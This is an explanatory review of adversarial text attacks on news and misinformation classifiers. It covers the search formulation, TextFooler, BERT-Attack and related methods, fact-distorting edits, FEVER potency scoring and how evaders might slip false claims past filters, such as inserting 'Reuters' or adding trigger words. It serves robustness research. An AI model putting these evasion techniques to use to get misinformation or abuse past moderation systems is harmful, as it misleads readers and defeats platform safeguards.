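# Preserving Meaning and Facts in Adversarial Text Attacks on News

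## What is an adversarial text attack, and why does it have to keep the meaning?

An adversarial text attack edits a text so that a model classifies it wrongly, although the correct classification stays the same. The model is usually a text classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or reliable and unreliable news. Researchers call the model under attack the victim and the edited text an adversarial example. Online platforms use classifiers to screen what people post, so anyone whose posts are repeatedly removed has a reason to try other wordings.

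Adversarial attacks are older than the neural networks that made them well known. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 in its guide to attacks on machine learning. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to an image's pixels could mislead image-recognition networks. From about 2017 others applied the idea to networks that process language. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) surveys this work.

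*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023), which introduces the BODEGA benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors, gives a hypothetical example from news. Someone who wants to cause panic posts the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" A filter trained on similar messages blocks it. The person changes "approaching" to "coming" and posts again. If the headline now gets through, the attack has worked. People did spread messages like this one in Poland in 2020. The edit keeps the meaning because the headline still makes the same false claim about the dust, the fire, the plant and the country. Changing "Ukrainian" to "Belarusian" might also have got the headline past the filter, but it would have given readers a different story.

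### The attack as a search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, put this into a general form. Let F be the victim and x a text whose correct class is y, and suppose that F gets it right, so F(x) = y. The attack looks for an edited text x′ that meets a goal and a list of constraints:

F(x′) ≠ y, and C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) all hold.

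The attacker's goal here is to get any wrong answer, but in a "targeted" attack it is to get a particular one. Each constraint C is a yes-or-no condition on the pair of texts. It might require that no more than a tenth of the words differ, that a replacement be the same part of speech as the original word, or that a similarity score stay above some minimum. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark paper on defences, instead requires only that a distance between the two texts, computed by some stand-in function, not exceed a fixed limit.

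In practice the search is a loop. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes the same group's software library, which builds every attack from four parts. A transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints reject the edits that break a rule. A goal function checks the victim's prediction on each remaining candidate, and a search method decides which candidates to develop further. One such attack changed a single word in a film review. "Perfect performance by the actor" became "Spotless performance by the actor", and the victim's prediction went from positive, with 99% confidence, to negative, with 100%.

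An attack is usually measured by its success rate, the share of texts correctly classified by the victim for which the search finds an x′. In the TextAttack paper, one small sentiment classifier labelled 77.30% of its test sentences correctly. After an attack called TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, it labelled 2.23% correctly, so the attack's success rate was about 97%.

### Why the correct answer must not move

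The formula cannot include the correct class of the edited text, because a program that could determine the correct class of any text would be a perfect classifier, and the victim model would be unnecessary. The constraints instead approximate a judgement that only a reader can make. When they are too loose, the search accepts edits that change the correct class.

In the simplest case, given by Zhang and colleagues, deleting a negation from a sentence flips its sentiment. A classifier that changes its answer to match has made no error, but the change still counts toward the attack's success rate.

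In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reword false claims so that an automatic fact-checker would stop rejecting them. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. A model changed the year to 2007, which is correct, and added an unsupported remark about filming in 2005. The fact-checker changed its verdict, so the rewrite would ordinarily count as a success, even though it no longer made the false claim. In the worst set of rewrites, where the models were told to drop or weaken details, the ordinary success rate was 78.40%, or 294 of 375 claims. When Cen and colleagues counted only rewrites that still made the original false claim, the rate fell to 0.27%, or one claim. Their automatic check for whether the claim survived agreed with human annotators on 87.5% of a sample, so the count of one is not exact, but errors at that rate are too few to explain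 the difference.

Keeping the meaning is therefore a way to keep the correct answer the same, and it usually works. Sometimes, though, an edit keeps the meaning and still changes the correct answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct class. The opposite case, in which an edit changes the meaning but not the correct answer, matters more for news. A match report with the wrong score is still a sports report, so a topic classifier that now files it under politics has made a real error, even though the report also contains a false statement.

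### Why images are easier

Keeping the meaning was not much of a problem in early work on image attacks. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly. If every change is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing, so limiting the size of the edit also keeps the correct answer the same.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a teaching study, runs the standard demonstration on handwritten digits. Its classifier labeled 98.63% of the clean test images correctly. The attacks used the classifier's own gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the error. No pixel could change by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, a single step cut accuracy to 60.20%, and twenty smaller steps cut it to 32.47%. The classifier had identified one image of a 7 with 99.86% confidence, but after an attack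 it labeled the image a 1.

Hummel and colleagues also attacked a spam filter by replacing the letter o with zeros, adding stray spaces and appending "Thanks for your time." None of the spam messages passed as ordinary mail. The image attack searched for the most damaging change, while the text edits were taken from a fixed list, without using the filter's outputs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that text classifiers are sturdier. It mostly shows how much an attack's strength depends on the search.

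The search is harder on text than on images because words are discrete. Models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and an attacker can adjust those numbers slightly, as if they were pixels, but the result generally doesn't correspond to an actual word. A reader or a spelling checker could also spot any edit. Some edits are nearly invisible, such as replacing a letter with one of the same shape from another alphabet, but Przybyła and colleagues point out that text has no equivalent of imperceptible noise.

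The more serious difference is that a small edit to a text can greatly change its meaning. Adding the word "not", replacing the name of a country, or changing one digit of a year can change a factual claim. A limit on the number of edits, the obvious equivalent of the pixel limit, does little to preserve meaning, so attacks on text also need constraints on meaning and grammar.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker can see

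Researchers sort the edits by the size of the unit. *Modeling the Attack* (2025), a study of detectors for machine-written text, uses the common scheme of three levels:

- Character-level edits alter the spelling inside a word, as in "netw0rk" for "network".
- Word-level edits replace, insert, delete or reorder whole words, as in "coming" for "approaching".
- Sentence-level edits rephrase a whole sentence, and with current language models the unit can be an entire article.

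Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute which words most affect its answer. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial filter, but NIST gives the main reason to study such attacks anyway, which is that they test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the response, and much depends on what the response contains.

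If the detector's answer includes a confidence score, the attacker can look for changes that lower it. Przybyła and colleagues trace one such attack on a propaganda detector, which labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. After trying 26 rewordings, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the label changed to "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. The researchers class this as a good example with a small change in meaning. That seems generous, since "despite" concedes a point and "given" offers it as a reason.

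If the model returns only its final decision, the attacker can't see how close a change came to flipping it. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *LBA* that most real services work this way. Attacks in this setting are called "hard-label", as opposed to "soft-label". They typically swap words for random synonyms until the decision flips, then put original words back and look for closer synonyms while checking that the decision stays flipped. Each check is a query, and queries cost money and can give the attacker away, so Guo and colleagues include a maximum number of queries in their definition of the attack. The first version that works is likely to be the most damaged, and an attacker who runs out of queries early has less chance to repair it.

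Real cases often fall in between. Przybyła and colleagues argue that someone trying to get past a social network's filter won't have the model but can probably guess its general type, because many developers build on the same few designs. They give their simulated attackers that knowledge, along with the training data and the scores, and call this setup grey-box.

### Three uses, and what a distorted text costs in each

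People run these attacks for different purposes, and a distorted text does a different kind of harm in each case. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, complain that most papers mix the purposes together. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already urged researchers to state their motives. Three purposes matter for news.

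One purpose of an attack is to test a model. A developer wants to know how often small rewordings lead to errors. If a rewording changes the correct answer, a model that gives the new answer is wrongly counted as making an error, and the developer may then try to fix a weakness the model does not have. Distorted texts also make comparisons between attacks unreliable. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an earlier attack built on a genetic algorithm, but its constraints were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, the genetic one succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose set and by 12.0% to 10.6% with a strict one. The strict set eliminated most of both methods' successes. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) argues that a success rate of 10–20% with valid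 examples is worth much more than 80–90% with nonsensical words, which is hard to dispute when the purpose is testing.

Another purpose is to imitate someone who wants to evade a filter. Someone spreading fake news gains nothing by making a reliable article look fake, so a realistic test starts with texts that the filter correctly blocks and tries to get them accepted. The altered text must also still have its intended effect on readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, point out that fake news has to mislead people after it passes the filter, and that hate speech fails at its purpose if it no longer reads as hateful. Similarly, a phishing email in strange English may reach the inbox but not deceive the people who read it.

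How much an evader can distort a text depends on its readers, though. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents, who know that someone has tampered with the file but do not mind as long as the content is intact. Similarly, a propagandist might accept a wrong date if the accusation survives. An attack that imitates an evader therefore does not always have to preserve every fact, and a test on news should state which facts the attacker needs.

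The third purpose is to make extra training data. In adversarial training, a developer adds edited texts to the training set so that the model learns to classify them correctly. In practice, each edited text keeps the original's label. If the edit changed the correct class, that label is wrong and the model learns from a mistake. For example, if an edit changes the number of dead in an accurate news report, a false report goes into the training set marked as reliable.

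*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) checks for this risk by measuring accuracy on ordinary texts, which can fall sharply if most of the added labels are wrong. With the examples from its own method, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.8, which suggests that most labels were still correct. In the TextAttack paper, by contrast, training the small sentiment classifier against TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 77.30% to 61.85%.

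Wrong labels could explain that fall, but adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary text somewhat even when the labels are right. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues tested this more closely by training one model with TextFooler's examples and another with examples made under the strict constraints. The first model became slightly less accurate on ordinary reviews, while the second became slightly more accurate. The first had also received 7,382 extra examples and the second only 825, so the amount of added text may account for part of the difference.

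## What should an attack on a news article leave unchanged?

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on an attack into four kinds, which protect different properties of a text. They illustrate each kind with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

- A semantics constraint requires the edited text to mean the same as the original. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks it.
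- A grammaticality constraint rules out new grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- An overlap constraint limits how far the characters may differ. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" is too far from the original, although a patient reader can still work it out.
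- A non-suspicion constraint requires that the text not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806, so a reader who knows Shakespeare may suspect a change.

Attacks that swap synonyms generally aim to meet all four constraints. Attacks that misspell words give up grammaticality, and attacks that rephrase whole sentences give up overlap. Some constraints depend on the setting. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence that looks normal in a kindergartner's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper.

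Dyrmishi and colleagues use two broader terms that depend on readers. An edited text is valid if readers give it the same class as the original, and natural if they think a person wrote it. The researchers measure naturalness by asking whether readers suspect that a program altered the text, can point to the changed words, see grammatical errors, and find the meaning clear and preserved. Preserving the meaning therefore counts towards naturalness, not validity. A positive film review that praises a different actor after the edit is still valid if readers still call it positive.

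### Same label, same meaning, same facts

For news, preserving "semantics" is too vague a requirement, because the word can refer to any of three standards. The loosest is label preservation, which requires only that the article's correct class stay the same. Meaning preservation requires readers to agree that the edited text says what the original said. Fact preservation requires every checkable statement to stay the same, including who did what, when, where, how many people were involved and who said so.

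People's ratings of meaning preservation depend on how researchers word the question. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes to any two sentences that differ by only a few words. They instead ask people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserve the meaning, and suggest accepting an edit only if the average rating is at least 4, or "agree". A reader could still give a 4 to a text with the wrong date, so someone has to check the facts by comparing the two texts statement by statement.

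The following news item is invented:

> Nordal Chemicals closed its plant in Port Elster on 3 March after a fire injured 14 workers. Investigators believe a faulty valve started the fire. "We warned managers about that valve in January," said Dana Reyes, a union official. The company said the smoke was not toxic.

If the original item is accurate, none of the nine edits in the table below preserves the facts. Each edit is made separately to the original. The third column is a guess at whether readers would say the meaning is the same.

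| What changes | Edit | Same meaning? | What the item now gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | "Nordal" to "Brenta" | No | Which company closed its plant |
| Date | "3 March" to "4 March" | Probably | The day of the closure |
| Figure | "14" to "40" | No | The number of injured |
| Place | "Port Elster" to "Port Amsel" | No | Where it happened |
| Quotation | "warned" to "told" | Probably | What Reyes actually said |
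| Attribution | "The company said" to "Doctors said" | No | Who vouches for the smoke |
| Negation | "not toxic" to "toxic" | No | What the company said about the smoke |
| Certainty | "believe" to "know" | Unclear | How far the investigation has got |
| Causal link | "started" to "worsened" | No | What investigators think the valve did |

The date and the quotation show that an edit can keep the meaning and still change a fact. "Told" is a reasonable synonym for "warned" in most sentences, but words in quotation marks should be the speaker's own. The attribution edit leaves the statement about the smoke unchanged, but readers have much more reason to believe it from doctors than from the company that had the fire.

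Whether the nine edits also change the correct label depends on what the classifier sorts news by. If it sorts by topic, none of them do, just as a match report with the wrong score is still a sports report. If it separates accurate from inaccurate reports, and a single false statement makes a report inaccurate, all nine change the label. *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (Flores and Hao, 2022) similarly defines a statement as fake if it is factually incorrect.

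Some datasets instead define the classes by where an article came from. One of the news collections that Chen and colleagues use marks articles as untrusted if they come from certain satirical, hoax or propaganda outlets, and as trusted if they come from an archive of ordinary news. If someone changes the number of injured in a trusted article, it is unclear which label the article should have under this definition, so a researcher who keeps the old label is making an assumption.

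Keeping the label unchanged preserves even less of an article's content if the original is false. If there was no fire in Port Elster, the report is just as false after an attack moves the fire to Port Amsel. The same is true of the headline about radioactive dust when "Ukrainian" is changed to "Belarusian".

All nine edits would satisfy the other three constraints of Morris and colleagues, because each changes one or two words, leaves the grammar intact and looks normal to a reader who has not seen the original.

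Preserving the facts isn't enough either. Calling Reyes "a union agitator" instead of "a union official" changes the item's slant more than its checkable content. A faithful edit therefore has to pass separate checks on meaning and facts.

### Attacks that change the facts on purpose

Some attacks deliberately change the facts to test whether a detector detects the change. *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes three such attacks. Fact distortion changes or exaggerates details, so that "12 people were injured in the shooting" becomes "24 people were killed in the shooting". Subject-object exchange reverses who did what to whom, so that a gangster shoots a policeman instead of the other way round. Cause confounding invents a causal link between unrelated events or leaves out part of a story. One example combines a sentence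 about the Boy Scouts admitting gay and lesbian members with another about a condom policy dating from 1992, to claim that the first led to the second.

Zhou and colleagues made such changes by hand to real articles that a detector called Fakebox had already accepted. Fakebox scores how closely an article resembles professional journalism, and a score of at least 0.6 out of 1 passes. Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout an article lowered its score by only 0.0073. Swapping subject and object did not change the score, which the researchers attributed to unchanged word frequencies. They also merged an article about Walmart (0.7151) with an unrelated one about politics in Cleveland (0.7652), and the result scored 0.8585, higher than either.

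These individual cases don't establish a success rate over many articles, and Fakebox was already a weak detector. On the unaltered dataset, it classified 52.77% of articles correctly and returned an unsure result for another 15.44%. It also rated more of the real articles as biased than as impartial. Still, the cases show that a high score for style is weak evidence that a story is true.

The detector's error here is that its output stays the same, F(x′) = F(x), although the correct class has changed. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls such adversarial examples "obstinate" and the ordinary kind "fickle". In its experiments, models judged whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences are paraphrases. The results suggest that training against fickle examples can make a model more vulnerable to obstinate ones. If the same holds for news, a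 detector trained to ignore harmless synonyms may also become more likely to ignore a changed name.

Flores and Hao tested for obstinate errors on a larger scale, with detectors built on the language model BERT. One detector, trained on articles from the 2016 US presidential election, was 98.8% accurate on unaltered test articles. When a script negated sentences in those articles, for example by changing "is" to "is not", the detector changed its answer for only 0.3% of them. This strongly suggests that the detector takes little or no account of what the articles claim. Even a detector that did so would not change its answer for every article, because the script did not negate every sentence and negating parts of a mostly false article need not make it true.

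Their test with names is cleaner. The researchers selected true statements that would become false if a politician from the other party replaced the one named. For example, they replaced John Kerry with Sarah Sanders in "John Kerry rejects suggestions of U.S. involvement in Turkey coup". The same detector changed its answer for 4.0% of these statements. A second detector, trained on short political statements, did so for 20.0%, but it was only 57.5% accurate on unaltered statements, so some of its changes may have been little better than chance. Both detectors correctly kept almost all their answers when the researchers removed adverbs such as "totally", but this is weak evidence of skill because they kept most of their answers whatever the researchers changed.

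More recent detectors also make mistakes when an edit leaves the facts unchanged. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) found that every detector it tested was vulnerable when a language model altered an article's sentiment. A test of a news detector therefore needs some edits that change a fact and some that change only the wording, each labeled by type.

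### Discounting edits with the wrong label

If an attack is allowed to change the correct answer, its score must account for mistakes in the new answers. Researchers worked out a way to do this for fact verification, in which a system decides whether evidence supports or refutes a short claim. The main test, FEVER, takes its evidence from Wikipedia and has a third answer for claims the evidence cannot settle.

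Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, start from claims whose correct labels are known. One claim names Phillip D'Antoni as the director of the film *Bullitt*. The evidence refutes it, because Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it. One rule reorders the claim into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", which the evidence still refutes. Another rule adds "not", which changes the correct label to "supported". The attacker submits a label with each new claim, so an attack may change the label as long as the submitted one is correct.

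Thorne and Vlachos define the potency of an attack as the average error rate of the systems under attack, counting only claims that human checkers have accepted. They then multiply this by the share of submitted claims that were accepted:

adjusted potency = acceptance rate × average error rate on accepted claims

A later paper by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, uses the word "potency" for a slightly different quantity. It multiplies the average error rate on all the claims, including the faulty ones, by an estimate of the share that are correct:

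potency = correct rate × average error rate on all claims

A correct claim is grammatical, has the right label and meets the rules of the task. The two formulas can give different results. Suppose an attacker submits 100 claims, of which 40 are correct, and a system gets 30 of those 40 wrong. It also disagrees with the attacker's label on all of the other 60, often because the label itself is wrong. Adjusted potency is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, which is the share of submissions that are both correct and effective. The later formula gives 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%, because it counts the system's disagreements on all 100 claims, including the 60 incorrect ones. The later formula takes less work, though, because people need to check only a sample.

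The discount made a large difference in practice. Thorne and colleagues tested several attacks on six systems and checked about 100 claims from each attack:

| Attack | Error rate on all claims | Correct rate | Potency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| No edit | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| Automatically learned rules, best version | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
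| Automatic paraphrase | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The automatic paraphrases caused the most apparent errors but had the lowest potency, well below that of unedited claims. To match the unedited claims, they would have needed a correct rate of about 66%, far above what sampling error in 100 claims could explain. Even the hand-written rules sometimes went wrong. One turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

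The organisers of a public competition on FEVER used this kind of scoring and had annotators check the labels, according to *DeSePtion* (2020), which describes one of the entries. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, also say an effective attack must have consistent labels and fluent text. Otherwise, they argue, a failure may only show that the system is sensitive to noise, not that its reasoning is flawed.

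Attacks on news would need a stricter definition of "correct". In FEVER, a claim with an added "not" can count as correct because its label has changed to match. An attack meant to preserve the facts should be scored with the same calculation, but the check should be whether the rewrite keeps each statement in the article. Cen and colleagues did something close to this when they counted only rewrites that still made the original false claim.

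### Do evaders have to hide their edits?

Chen and colleagues think that real evaders mostly do not have to hide their edits. Someone who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and wants readers to understand it. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries. In their view, an attacker should sacrifice small edits and good grammar when they conflict with these goals.

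To support this, they compare two attacks on an offensive sentence about a toaster. A standard synonym attack replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic". A more realistic attacker put a space in the middle of the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. The second version looks much stranger, but any reader can understand it, while the first no longer conveys the original meaning.

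The argument is convincing for abuse, but the evidence is thinner for news. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge whether the harmful meaning survived in fake reviews and toxic comments, but not in news. They define the harmful meaning of misinformation as "exaggerated and satirical contents", so an attack could change the claim itself as long as the text remained exaggerated. Their own attack, which uses simple tricks such as misspellings and added words, succeeded on 72.4% and 64.2% of texts in two toxic-comment datasets, but on only 7.2% and 4.4% in two news datasets.

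This attack tries to make untrusted news look reliable by inserting the word "Reuters" five times before the text and thirty times after it. Chen and colleagues say that this leaves the main content unaffected, which is true by their definition. But even a single "Reuters" at the top of an article reads as a credit to the news agency, so it adds a false statement about the source. Thirty-five of them would make most readers suspect that something had gone wrong with the text.

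Dyrmishi and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, arguing that texts readers find invalid or unnatural are not relevant threats. Their example is an altered fake news story that mentions a "Donald Hobo". Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, clear up part of the dispute by separating two requirements. An edit is imperceptible if people cannot find it even with both versions in front of them, which is generally impossible for text. It is non-suspicious if someone who sees only the edited version does not suspect it. Phishing emails have to be non-suspicious because security courses teach people to look for errors. Tonni and colleagues also treat suspicion as a matter of degree. In a film review,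 "gaced" for "graced" could be a typing error, but "the kind of social textures and lifelike" is much harder to explain.

What an attack must preserve depends on the attacker's message and its readers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* repeats a distinction from older work on spam between a spammer who wants to get any message through and one who wants to get a particular message through. A spammer selling pills can write a new text from scratch, so it doesn't have to overlap with an earlier version. Most of the grammar doesn't matter either, as long as readers understand what is for sale and how to buy it. The spammer can replace "pills" with a synonym, but one wrong character in the web address would keep readers from reaching the seller.

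Someone spreading a specific false claim has less freedom. The attacker can completely reword the headline about radioactive dust, so Chen and colleagues are right that the size of the edit is unimportant. But the new wording has to make the same claim with the same certainty, since "could be approaching" would cause less panic.

The headline may also have to look normal, depending on who reads it. People in a private group who already believe the story about the dust might accept "R4dioactive", much as people who download pirated documents accept a tampered file. Strangers don't have that reason to overlook a digit in the middle of a word, and it makes the headline look like it didn't come from a newsroom.

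A smaller disagreement concerns training data. Zhang and colleagues accept invalid words and grammatical errors only when the aim is to make the model more robust, while Chen and colleagues want small, high-quality edits for that same aim. Either position can be right, depending on whether the model will receive misspelt text in use. The table below lists the criteria each use requires.

| Use | Label | Meaning | Facts | Grammar | Overlap | Non-suspicion |
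| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test a topic classifier | Same | Optional | Optional | Needed, unless testing typos | Useful | Optional |
| Test a fact-checker | Same, or correctly relabelled | Same, unless relabelled | Same, unless relabelled | Needed | Useful | Optional |
| Make training data | Same, or correctly relabelled | Same if the label depends on it | Same if the label depends on truth | Disputed | Useful | Optional |
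| Imitate a spammer | Still spam | The offer | Links and contact details | Optional | Optional | Helpful |
| Spread a specific false claim to strangers | Still false | The claim | Those in the claim | Needed | Optional | Needed |
| Spread it among people who believe it | Still false | The claim | Those in the claim | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Test whether a detector notices a changed fact | Changes from true to false | Changes at a known point | One changes, the rest stay | Needed | Needed | Needed |

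## How do word-substitution attacks choose their words, and why does the meaning shift?

Word-substitution attacks use only rough proxies for these criteria. The standard attacks date from 2018 to 2021, but researchers still test against them. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new detector of altered texts on four attacks, all from 2020 or earlier.

### TextFooler step by step

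*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduces TextFooler, an attack designed for models that return a confidence score with each answer. TextFooler attacks one text at a time, in four steps.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the victim's score for the correct class falls. If F_Y(X) is the score that text X gets for its correct class Y, the importance of a word w is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If the deletion alone changes the victim's answer, the program adds the rise in the score of the new class. It then removes function words such as "the", "when" and "none" from the list, mainly to protect the grammar.
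2. **Fetch neighbours.** For the most important word, the program collects up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The embeddings are "counter-fitted": their makers used lists of synonyms and antonyms to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
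3. **Filter.** The program drops neighbours that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining one into the text and compares the versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a single list of numbers. Candidates below a minimum similarity drop out.
4. **Swap.** If any remaining candidates change the victim's answer, the program uses the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score of the correct class most, and moves on to the next word.

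The last rule affects the meaning most. The item about Nordal Chemicals shows why, with invented scores. A topic classifier gives "Business" a score of 0.90, and deleting "plant" lowers it the most, to 0.60. The neighbours of "plant" include "factory", "facility" and "shrub", which are all nouns. With "factory" the score is 0.88, with "facility" 0.80, and with "shrub" 0.65. If "shrub" passes the sentence filter, TextFooler keeps it because it lowers the score the most.

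Jin and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, a collection of short news items in four classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology). The accuracy of a classifier built on BERT fell from 94.2% to 12.5%. The attack changed 22.0% of the words on average, or about nine in a typical 43-word item. On a set of real and fake news articles, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3% with 11.7% of the words changed, or roughly 100 in an average article of 885. Much of the drop depends on the ranking step. When the researchers changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on AG News fell only to 80.8%.

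Making a real article look fake was easy, but making a fake one look real was much harder, so the overall figure probably overstates how often the attack would get fake news past a filter.

### How the other attacks differ

The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) came a year earlier. It also uses counter-fitted embeddings, but takes only the eight nearest words and keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model. From those four, it picks the word that most raises the score of the wrong class. It chooses which position to change at random, favouring words with many neighbours, rather than ranking words by importance.

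The search imitates natural selection. The program makes 60 versions of the text, each with one word changed, and ranks them by the victim model's score for the wrong class. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, then receives one further swap. The search runs for at most 20 generations. On film reviews it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 52% for a plain greedy search with the same swap step. However, it is slow, and in a later comparison it needed 28,508 queries per fake-news article, compared with 4,403 for TextFooler.

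PWWS (2019), short for "probability weighted word saliency", takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms. It ranks each word by combining the word's importance to the victim model with how much swapping it changes the model's output. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* that PWWS ranks the words only once and then swaps them in that order. Swapping the first and third words might be enough to fool the model, but PWWS has to swap the second before it reaches the third, so it tends to change more words than necessary.

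The next three attacks replaced the dictionary with a masked language model, which has learned to fill in a hidden word from the words around it. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) either replaces an important word with one of BERT's 50 most likely fillers or inserts a new word next to it. The method is meant to avoid replacements that ignore the context, such as "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". It drops fillers that make the sentence too different from the original and, for replacements, those that are a different part of speech from the word they replace.

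The attack in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues explain that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. With the word visible, the suggestions should stay closer to it. On the fake-news articles, the attack changed 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article, which was far fewer than TextFooler changed, and it still cut accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5%.

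CLARE, introduced by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, can replace a word, insert one, or merge a two-word noun phrase into a single word. At each position, the program tries all three edits and keeps the one that most lowers the victim model's score for the correct class. It then applies the kept edits in order of their effect until the model's predicted class changes.

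| Attack | First released | Source of new words | What it changes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic attack | 2018 | Counter-fitted embeddings | A random word, usually one with many neighbours |
| PWWS | 2019 | WordNet | The word with the highest combined score |
| TextFooler | 2019 | Counter-fitted embeddings | The word whose deletion hurts the score most |
| BAE | 2020 | BERT, with the word hidden | The word whose deletion hurts the score most |
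| BERT-Attack | 2020 | BERT, with the word visible | The word whose masking hurts the score most |
| CLARE | 2020 | RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with the words hidden | The edit that hurts the score most |

Newer work mainly changes the attacker's access and the form of the edit. *Breaking BERT* (2025) attacks a sentiment classifier for tweets using the victim model's gradients, which an outsider would not have. Guo and colleagues' LBA (2026) attacks victim models that return only a decision. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) puts a string of unrelated words in front of the text. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of a positive film review made the classifier label it negative. This method preserves every statement in the original text, but readers would easily notice the addition. Gradients and smaller query budgets don't help a program determine whether a replacement word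 means the same as the original. The bigger change is that a language model can now rewrite the whole article instead of substituting individual words.

### Where the meaning gets lost

Embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, even if they aren't synonyms. "Wednesday" and "Thursday" have similar embeddings because they occur in the same places in news reports. Opposites can also be close. Yang and colleagues give "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly" as the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. Counter-fitting moves "cheaper" away from "expensive" because it uses a list of antonyms that includes the pair. Two weekdays are neither synonyms nor antonyms, so counter-fitting may leave them close together. It also lets through words with narrower meanings. Jin and colleagues report "a kid is running" turning into "a girl is running",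 which specifies the child's sex when the original didn't.

Many words have several meanings, and a replacement can match the wrong one. TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows someone the ransom money, and in another error it replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". A good dictionary does not prevent this, because the program still has to pick the right entry. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from PWWS, which altered a review praising "a good film" and the talent "behind the camera" to read "a commodity film" and "bum the camera". "Commodity" is a synonym for the noun "good", and "bum" for the noun "behind", but the review used "good" as an adjective and "behind" as a preposition.

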